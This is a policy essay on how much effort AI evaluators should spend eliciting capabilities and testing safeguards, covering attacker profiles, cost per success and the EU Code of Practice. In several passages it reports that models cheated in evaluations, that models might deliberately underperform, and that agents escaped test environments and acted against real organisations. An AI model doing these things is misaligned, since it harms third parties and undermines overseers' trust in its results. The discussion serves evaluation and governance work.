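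The UK AI Security Institute had less time than it needed to test how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. In long simulated hacking runs, the software it used failed to supply up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning. Without these summaries, an evaluator would find it harder to tell whether a model failed because it was unable to do the task, was confused or was deliberately underperforming.

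METR had access to non-public material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. This criticism of the argument isn't evidence that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

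## How much effort is enough?

A reader who knows every setting of a test still has to judge whether the tester tried hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, calls the right amount of elicitation an open question, because evaluators can always find another way to improve a model's score. Researchers have suggested four answers: match the likely attacker's effort, exceed it by a margin, continue until the score stops rising, or stop when success costs more than the attacker could pay.

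### Matching the attacker

A misuse test should predict what particular people could do with a model, so it makes sense for the tester to put in as much effort as those people would. A tester who puts in less misses real dangers, and one who puts in more finds dangers that none of those people could bring about.

The tester first has to say who the attacker is, and developers are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer a score of 75% for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but asks for more detail on what resources the developer assumes attackers have.

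*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. To model someone with basic AI skills, a tester might try only jailbreak prompts. To model an expert, the tester might add fine-tuning, systematic prompt search and scaffolds. Zhang wants testers to commit to a profile in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before running it. Otherwise a developer could choose an attacker after seeing the results, picking one weak enough to make them look reassuring.

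Zhang describes two profiles. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months in a shared university laboratory, with little money and little experience of AI. The other is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure, commercial hacking tools and moderate funds, who want a quick payoff and know little about their targets. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so even a very large set of factual biology questions could show little about how much the model would help. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with doctorates to plan a project. The criminals need information about their targets, so the test should measure how well the model supplies it over several linked sessions.

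Matching also has a statistical weakness, because a red team that matches the typical attacker will usually underestimate the most successful one. Suppose 20 groups, each exactly as able as the red team, attempt the same task. If only luck separates their results, the chance that at least one does better than the red team is 20 in 21, or about 95%.

### Adding a margin

That is one reason to try harder than any single attacker would. The Google DeepMind paper says that doing this for every capability test is probably too conservative. For safeguard tests, however, it recommends giving the red team advantages, such as exact knowledge of how the safeguards work or filters with looser settings, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the team. A developer that followed both recommendations would test its safeguards harder, relative to the attacker, than its models' capabilities.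 Cost may explain the difference, since telling a red team how a filter works is nearly free, while more elicitation takes computing power and staff time.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument for hacking, points out that a state may have a private database of software flaws that evaluators can't get. More prompting can't make up for that, but the developer can instead leave a margin by setting its capability threshold lower, so that a model counts as dangerous before it reaches the level that would really worry anyone.

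The size of the margin should depend partly on how long attackers will have the model. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a hacking challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. If prices fell that fast, a developer worried about attackers with $1,000 would need to test with about $10,000 at today's prices to cover the first year, and $100,000 to cover two. Irregular also recommends a buffer for attackers who have better tools than the tester. A large enough margin would cover nearly all attackers but would also cause many false alarms.

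### Can a red team stand in for the attackers?

Redwood Research offers a way to judge whether a team's effort was enough without finding the model's true limit. The red team stands in for the attackers. If the team is at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers and can't cause the simulated harm, the attackers probably can't cause the real harm. The argument depends on comparing the two groups' labour and skills, and how well it works depends on which attackers the team represents.

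There is a strong argument that a developer's red team can at least match the effort of novices acting alone. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each would probably be more skilled. A team that large also allows for the chance that one of many attackers gets lucky. Novices can borrow methods that experts publish, but so can the contractors, provided the developer repeats the tests as methods improve. If a later test goes badly, the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards or withdraw it. The team does need the right skills for each test, since good biologists may be poor at getting past refusals.

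A funded group of five criminals working full time for six months would put in about 5,200 hours, and 100 contractors would exceed that in two weeks. But a group with six months can wait for a good opportunity and learn from failures in ways that a two-week test can't reproduce. In the terrorism cases that Zhang cites, only about a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to plan. Zhang treats these figures as a rough guide, since they don't come from attacks that used AI. Contractors may not be an adequate stand-in for a state with private data, however many the developer hires.

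If a model's weights are public, the developer's testers have to stand in for everyone who will ever use it. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Someone may discover a better scaffold or training method years later and apply it to the same weights. The developer can repeat its tests and learn that the model has become dangerous, but it can't take the model back. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss stood in only for a well-funded expert using the methods of 2025. To cover later attackers, a developer has to forecast how far elicitation will improve and leave a margin for it. Without a credible forecast, the stand-in argument doesn't justify releasing the weights.

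### Continuing until the curve flattens

A tester who doesn't want to guess how much effort attackers would make can keep increasing the effort until the score stops rising. METR (2026) lists this as a common way to report capability, but notes that it isn't well defined if the score never levels off.

Whether a curve looks flat also depends on how much the tester increases the token budget at each step. Suppose a model's success rate rises by 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the budget, as in AISI's illustration for hacking. A tester who goes from 100 million tokens to 110 million will see a rise of only about 0.7 points and may conclude that the curve has flattened. Going to 200 million would add 5.4 points. Testers should therefore check for a plateau by doubling the budget.

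AISI is trying to make the rule more precise by defining "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Suppose a model can solve tasks that take a human up to one hour with 2 million tokens and up to eight hours with 20 million, but nothing longer with 50 million or 100 million. A test with 20 million tokens is then informative about how hard a task the model can solve, though more tokens might still make the model more reliable on tasks it can already solve.

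Reach can also stop rising because the test contains no harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on turns or time. And a plateau shows only that more of the same won't help, but a different set-up still might. In the Naptime tests, for example, Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off at only half of what GPT-4 Turbo scored with better tools.

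Evaluators need a rule for how many times to repeat a test as well as one for how much effort to put into each attempt. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that stops repeating a test once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without noticeably changing the scores. It requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a rare success may be what the test is meant to find. But if the token budget for each run is too small, the score will be too low, however precisely the software estimates it.

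Evaluators may run out of time while more effort is still raising scores. In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models. A little work on the scaffold raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do. Newer models have since overtaken o1, but the problem remains. If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test a new kind of model, they may be able to warn of its dangers only after its release.

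### Cost per success

Irregular's approach starts from the attacker's budget. It recommends reporting

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run. That is only $224 per success, which makes the model more useful to an attacker than its low success rate suggests. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 262 attempts and would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. In a harder challenge, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40 each, or $965 per success.

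Cost per success changes with the budget for each attempt. In the invented example below, a tester gives a model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks. For simplicity, every attempt uses its whole budget, although in practice successful attempts stop early.

| Budget per attempt | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $500 | $25 |
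| $10 | 30 | $1,000 | $33 |
| $50 | 40 | $5,000 | $125 |

With $1, almost every attempt ends before the model makes much progress. With $5, it can finish the easier tasks. Beyond that, most of the extra money is spent on attempts where the model has already made a fatal mistake or faces a task it can't do. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on difficult challenges in their own tests. AISI suggests using the dip to choose a budget without overspending.

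However, the model can solve more tasks if testers spend beyond the budget with the lowest average cost per success. In the example, it solves 20 tasks at that budget and 40 at the largest. A tester who stopped at $5 would miss the other 20, which may include the most dangerous ones. The last few successes also cost more than the average. Raising the budget from $10 to $50 costs another $4,000 and solves ten more tasks, or $400 for each extra success. A criminal group with a few thousand dollars could pay that. An attacker who will break into any vulnerable system may stay near the budget with the lowest average cost, but one who wants a particular system may have good reason to spend much more.

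If the model never succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the amount spent still matters. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the tester abandoned after $2. After n independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so the tester can rule out only costs per success below about a third of the total spent. To rule out a cost below $10,000, the tester would have to spend about $30,000 without a single success, so even a tester who is exactly as good as the attacker needs a bigger budget than the attacker.

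Irregular's measure best fits attackers who can try many targets and retry with little consequence. A state trying to enter one well-guarded network may have only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so its chance of success in those attempts matters more than what they cost. METR says such measures should ideally count every cost, including the cost of running experiments, and not only the cost of the model. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, a failed attempt could waste weeks and scarce materials, and the price of the tokens would hardly matter.

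Testers can run a test up to the largest token budget that any relevant attacker could afford and publish the full curve of performance against budget, so they don't have to choose a single attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low end shows what those with fewer resources could achieve. Fine-tuning and expert time are harder to treat this way, because each level of effort may require a separate test.

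### Equal spending on unequal tests

A developer can't correct an imbalance between capability tests and refusal tests just by spending the same on both, because an extra dollar spent on one can teach the developer more than an extra dollar spent on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $10,000 on each. The capability score reaches 30% after the first $2,000, and the other $8,000 raises it only to 31%. For the refusal test, the developer pays an expert $200 an hour for 50 hours. The expert finds no universal jailbreak but would have found one after 60 hours. Moving $2,000 from the capability test to the refusal test would have paid for the other 10 hours, which would have revealed that the safeguards could fail completely, and would have lowered the capability score by less than one point.

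The money can also be more useful in the capability test. FAR.AI needed only $24 to find a universal jailbreak for hacking in Grok 4.5. More attacks could show how many other weaknesses the model had, but a developer would already know that the model's refusals would not stop a determined attacker. If the model's hacking score was still rising with every doubling of the budget, the next $1,000 would be better spent on measuring that capability.

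Sometimes a developer should put nearly all its effort into one side. If it plans to publish a model's weights, attackers can remove the model's refusals, so a refusal test provides almost no evidence about the worst misuse. If the developer has already assumed that a model is over a threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra's High threshold in biology, more capability testing won't change that decision, and the effort is more useful on safeguards. A test is adequate if raising its effort to the attacker's level would be unlikely to change the release decision. Two tests can both meet that standard with very different amounts of effort.

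### When more effort misleads

Extra effort can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Redwood Research gives the example of fine-tuning a model to misbehave whenever it sees a particular year in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that, so a model's success after such training wouldn't show that it could do it before. Testers can avoid this by making the training tasks less like the test. But if the tasks differ too much, the training may no longer correct a model that underperforms only on the test.

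Keeping the best of many set-ups also inflates scores, especially when the test has few questions. In the earlier example of sixteen equally good prompts, the luckiest score would be about 68% on a 25-question test, compared with about 59% on a 100-question test. Testers can run fewer tasks when each one is long and expensive, so they need to set some aside to check the winning set-up.

A model may also reach the goal by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the test software for the answer. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but the software it used to count the attempts may have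 missed some. Asking the models does not solve this problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Even when testers catch the cheating, they may not know how to score it. METR (2026) had this problem when estimating the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

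| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes credits it with work it didn't do. But counting them as failures may understate its ability, since the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A bigger token budget would not have solved this problem, and might have given the model more opportunities to cheat.

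High-effort tests can also cause harm. To measure what seven models could really do, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave them access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' hacking filters in an exercise with 122 runs. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during the testing. It has since changed the security of its evaluations and says more work remains.

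## What standards for elicitation effort exist or are proposed?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much effort to put into a test. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has rules on elicitation effort, but it sets no budget in tokens, attempts or money.

### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba,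 four of the developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no details about elicitation. If the Act covers their models, they must show compliance another way.

The Code has separate rules for capability tests and for tests of safeguards.

| | Capability tests (Appendix 3.2) | Safeguard tests (Appendix 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | At least state of the art | At least state of the art |
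| Amount of effort | At least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do | Depends on how far the safety decision relies on the safeguards |
| Conditions | Tools and scaffolds like those the model will have in use | Includes attacks, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning |
| Tokens, attempts or expert hours | No number | No number |

Capability tests therefore have a minimum level of effort tied to an attacker, while the effort required in safeguard tests depends on the developer's argument. This suits an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability and so doesn't rely on refusals. But a capability score that is too low can also lead to light testing of the safeguards, as it can under OpenAI's framework.

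The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Appendix 3.2 applies to "the model evaluations" and covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. A refusal test measures a propensity, so a regulator could argue that safeguard testers must match the attacker too. The Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which supports this reading but doesn't settle the question.

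Developers also choose which attackers their elicitation has to match. Under Appendix 3.2, these are the misuse actors in the risk scenarios that developers write themselves, and the Code requires only that the scenarios be "appropriate". A developer whose scenario involves a lone novice has to do much less elicitation than one whose scenario involves a well-funded criminal group.

Appendix 3.4 covers the resources for both kinds of test. Evaluators need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This is longer than the roughly ten days METR had for OpenAI's o1 models, but the number of days doesn't determine the amount of effort. Over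 20 eight-hour days, two evaluators would work 320 hours in total and ten would work 1,600, and either team could have a small or large token budget.

The same appendix calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. It has no similar provision for faults that make safeguards look stronger than they are, such as the overloaded server whose error messages Erdem initially counted as refusals.

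Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless they searched and found nobody qualified, or the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, a developer has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks. Weak elicitation of the new model could therefore exempt it from outside tests. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring a wide safety margin and ruling out the exception if there are other reasons to think the risk has risen.

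### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

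On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce severe risks.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. These are the most prominent cases, and although they are not about elicitation effort, they could affect how developers test. A company whose main legal worry is a model escaping may cut off internet access during capability tests, and the scores will then understate what an attacker with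 internet access could do.

The AI Office's recent work on evaluation has focused on who does the testing. In July it held a workshop on scoring outside evaluators for their skills and their independence from developers, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A workshop in January 2027 will discuss embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such access should last and when a developer may redact the findings. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The rules require those people to have appropriate computing resources, staff and money.

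Better evaluators with more access would probably elicit more, but they would still need to decide when to stop. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the Code for letting developers make such decisions without disclosing them as decisions. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes in GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, which reflects a preference for one kind of error over another. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and that developers explain their decision at each one.

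This would let the AI Office see whether one company stopped testing much earlier than the others, but not whether they had all stopped too early, because Martino Lena deliberately leaves the standard open.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

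### The AI Security Institute's checklist

"State of the art" is a vague standard unless evaluators agree on what good elicitation looks like. In its 2025 protocol, the AI Security Institute tries to set this out as a checklist for its own teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test answers from leaking into the material used for elicitation, and allow for differences between the training tasks and the test tasks. They then fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help.

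Researchers also have to report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Knowing how many prompts a team tried helps readers allow for luck in the team's best score.

The checklist makes experiments easier to compare and repeat, but it doesn't set how much effort they require. A team could follow it carefully with a budget of 1 million tokens or 100 million. The institute also describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two competent teams could disagree about whether they had tried all the useful prompts. The checklist is a protocol for capability experiments, so it doesn't specify how hard to attack a model's safeguards.

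### What developers promise

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, graded 12 of these frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria most relevant to elicitation effort are below.

| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
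|---|---|---|
| Capability tests: thorough elicitation that matches real attackers | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft, 75%; five developers, 0% |
| Capability tests: allowing for later improvements in elicitation | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | — |
| Safeguards: describing in words how strong they must be | OpenAI, 75% | Anthropic, 50%; Meta, 10% |
| Safeguards: a numerical standard | 10% | Nobody higher |
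| Safeguards: showing that they meet the standard | Six developers, 25% | — |
| Safeguards: outside verification | OpenAI and G42, 25% | Anthropic, 10% |

In writing, the leading developers promise more for capability tests than for safeguard tests. OpenAI describes several elicitation methods in detail but lists its methods for testing safeguards only as possibilities. Meta commits to stress-testing safeguards only for models it isn't considering for outside release. No developer commits to a numerical target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

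If developers test as they promise, the best of them are more likely to test safeguards too weakly than to test capabilities too weakly. The frameworks of the five developers that scored 0% on elicitation provide no assurance about capability tests either.

The scores exaggerate the difference, though, because the criteria aren't equally hard to meet. A developer can score well on elicitation by describing good methods, but the safeguard criteria also required evidence, in advance, that the safeguards would be strong enough. Safeguard commitments can also be defined in terms of attackers. Anthropic's framework at the time required that people with realistic access and resources be highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. This requirement is similar to the Code's rule for capability tests, but it doesn't include a number.

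The study graded only what the frameworks promised, and companies' practice can be better or worse. OpenAI's framework gave only a vague list of possible tests, but the company's heavy attacks on Astra's safeguards went well beyond that. xAI promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Some of the grades are out of date because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the study assessed.

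These promises now have some legal force in California, where SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a developer broke a promise of 500 hours of expert attacks than a promise of "appropriate" testing. The law could therefore discourage developers from making specific promises, which are the most useful kind, unless regulators also require numbers.

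### Proposals for setting a budget

The simplest proposal is to fix the amount of effort before seeing any results, as Zhang suggests for the choice of attacker. Suppose each 10-hour block of expert work has a 20% chance of finding a serious jailbreak. A developer that commits to 50 hours has a 67% chance of finding one. A developer that is free to stop when the results look good, and stops after 20 hours without a finding, had only a 36% chance. If neither finds one, both can truthfully report that experts found no serious jailbreak.

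A fixed budget is less important if developers publish full curves of performance against effort, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for capability tests. Developers could do the same for safeguards by plotting how the share of harmful requests the model answers changes with the number of attempts or expert hours. Readers would still need to know the largest budget tested, because the curve doesn't show results at larger budgets.

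*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) proposes giving a simulated attacker a fixed amount of computing power and letting the attacker choose whether to use it for more attempts, longer runs, refining prompts or training the model further on its own successes. With 8 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost tens of dollars to rent, this improved a hacking agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag exercises by more than 40%.

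This rules out the common mistake of under-eliciting a model by using the whole budget on a method that doesn't suit it. A single budget could also cover getting past the safeguards and using the answers, so that nobody assumes an attacker could use the same resources twice. But computing power is a poor measure of what an attacker needs when the main obstacle is expertise or laboratory work.

Another option is to have outsiders compete to elicit a model's capabilities. For *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov of the nonprofit Palisade Research opened two hacking competitions to teams of AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. Petrov and Volkov suggest offering such prizes regularly, alongside developers' own tests.

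A contest takes the decision about when to stop away from the developer, and people with different ideas can find set-ups that one team would miss. Some companies already do something similar for safeguards by paying outsiders for jailbreaks. But prize money doesn't show how many hours the contestants worked. Contests also suit hacking much better than biology, because a program can check a flag and a practice server is safe to share. And if contestants can use only released models, the results come too late for the release decision.

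### What a report would have to include

Reporting standards leave the amount of effort to developers but require them to disclose it. In 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers how testers elicited the model, what the test measured, and how the results affected decisions, and it includes a three-page template. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk, which covers measuring capabilities and red-teaming safeguards.

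Readers need the same facts about both kinds of test to compare them. In this invented report, a developer is worried about five criminals who work full time for six months, or about 5,200 hours in total.

| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Five criminals, six months | Five criminals, six months |
| Access | Helpful-only model, no filters, internet | Finished product with all filters, ordinary accounts |
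| Expert hours | 520 | 52 |
| Attempts | 10 per task | 1 per request |
| Token budget per attempt | 50 million | 20,000 |
| Training compute | 500 GPU-hours, to fine-tune the model | None; nobody trained an automated attacker |
| Result after half the expert hours | 40% of tasks solved | 1% of requests answered |
| Final result | 41% of tasks solved | 2% of requests answered |

The hours are easier to compare because both tests use the same threat actor. The capability team worked for 10% of the time the criminals have, and the safeguard team for 1%. An expert may achieve in an hour what takes a criminal a week, so these percentages don't prove that the safeguard test was too light. The last two rows suggest that it was, though, because doubling the expert hours barely changed the capability result but doubled the number of harmful requests answered. The developer should therefore put its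 next hours into attacking the safeguards.

Without the rows on effort, the same report would show only that the model solves 41% of tasks and refuses 98% of harmful requests. Readers could easily conclude that the model's dangerous capabilities are well understood and its defences are strong.

### Objections

**Cost.** Leading developers can afford large token budgets, at least for hacking tests. The AI Security Institute spent an average of about $10 on each 50-million-token attempt, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. Plotting results against token budget needn't cost much more, because testers can take the results for smaller budgets from the same long runs. Expert labor is more expensive. At $200 an hour, 500 hours of expert attacks would cost $100,000 for each field, and laboratory trials could cost even more.

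Cost is therefore a better objection to requiring many expert hours than to requiring a large token budget. The objection is also stronger for small companies. The Code allows them simplified compliance, and the AI Office may offer support, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. Cost is a weak reason not to report effort, since the developer already knows what it spent.

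A fixed budget could quickly become obsolete. For example, a token budget typical of mid-2025 would have been far too low for the models released that November. A "state of the art" standard wouldn't become outdated in this way, but it is much harder to check.

A budget set in dollars would buy more tokens as prices fell. At the institute's average cost, $100 buys about 500 million tokens, and if prices fell tenfold it would buy 5 billion. But the budget wouldn't adjust for better scaffolds or for models that make better use of the same tokens. The AI Office could instead put numbers in guidance that it revises every few months, without changing the Code's general rule.

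Developers who know the budget in advance can design for it. A company that expects 100 attempts per request could strengthen its safeguards just enough to withstand 100. In a capability test, it could choose tasks that need slightly more tokens than the limit allows, so that even a capable model would fail. A minimum can also become the usual amount. Twenty business days may be plenty for a familiar kind of model and too little for a new one, but a developer that stops on day 20 can cite the Code in either case.

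Curves make this harder, because a sudden jump just after the official budget would look suspicious. Regulators could also have outside evaluators choose some of the tasks and budgets without telling the developer in advance. These measures require evaluators with enough access and money to run their own tests, so a numerical standard would make outside testing more important.

Publishing token limits and attempt counts tells attackers little about how to attack a model, but publishing results together with effort can help them choose which model to attack. If one company reports that experts needed 10 minutes to get past its safeguards and another reports 7 hours, a criminal would probably target the first. Attackers could often learn this by trying a few products, and publicity gives the company with weaker safeguards a reason to improve them. Still, a developer could reasonably publish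 a range, or withhold the figure until it has fixed the weakness.

The AI Office can receive exact figures under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The public would then have to trust the office, which has a small evaluation unit, to notice when a test was too weak. As a partial solution, suggested by one of the questions for the January workshop, reports could indicate what the developer has removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions.
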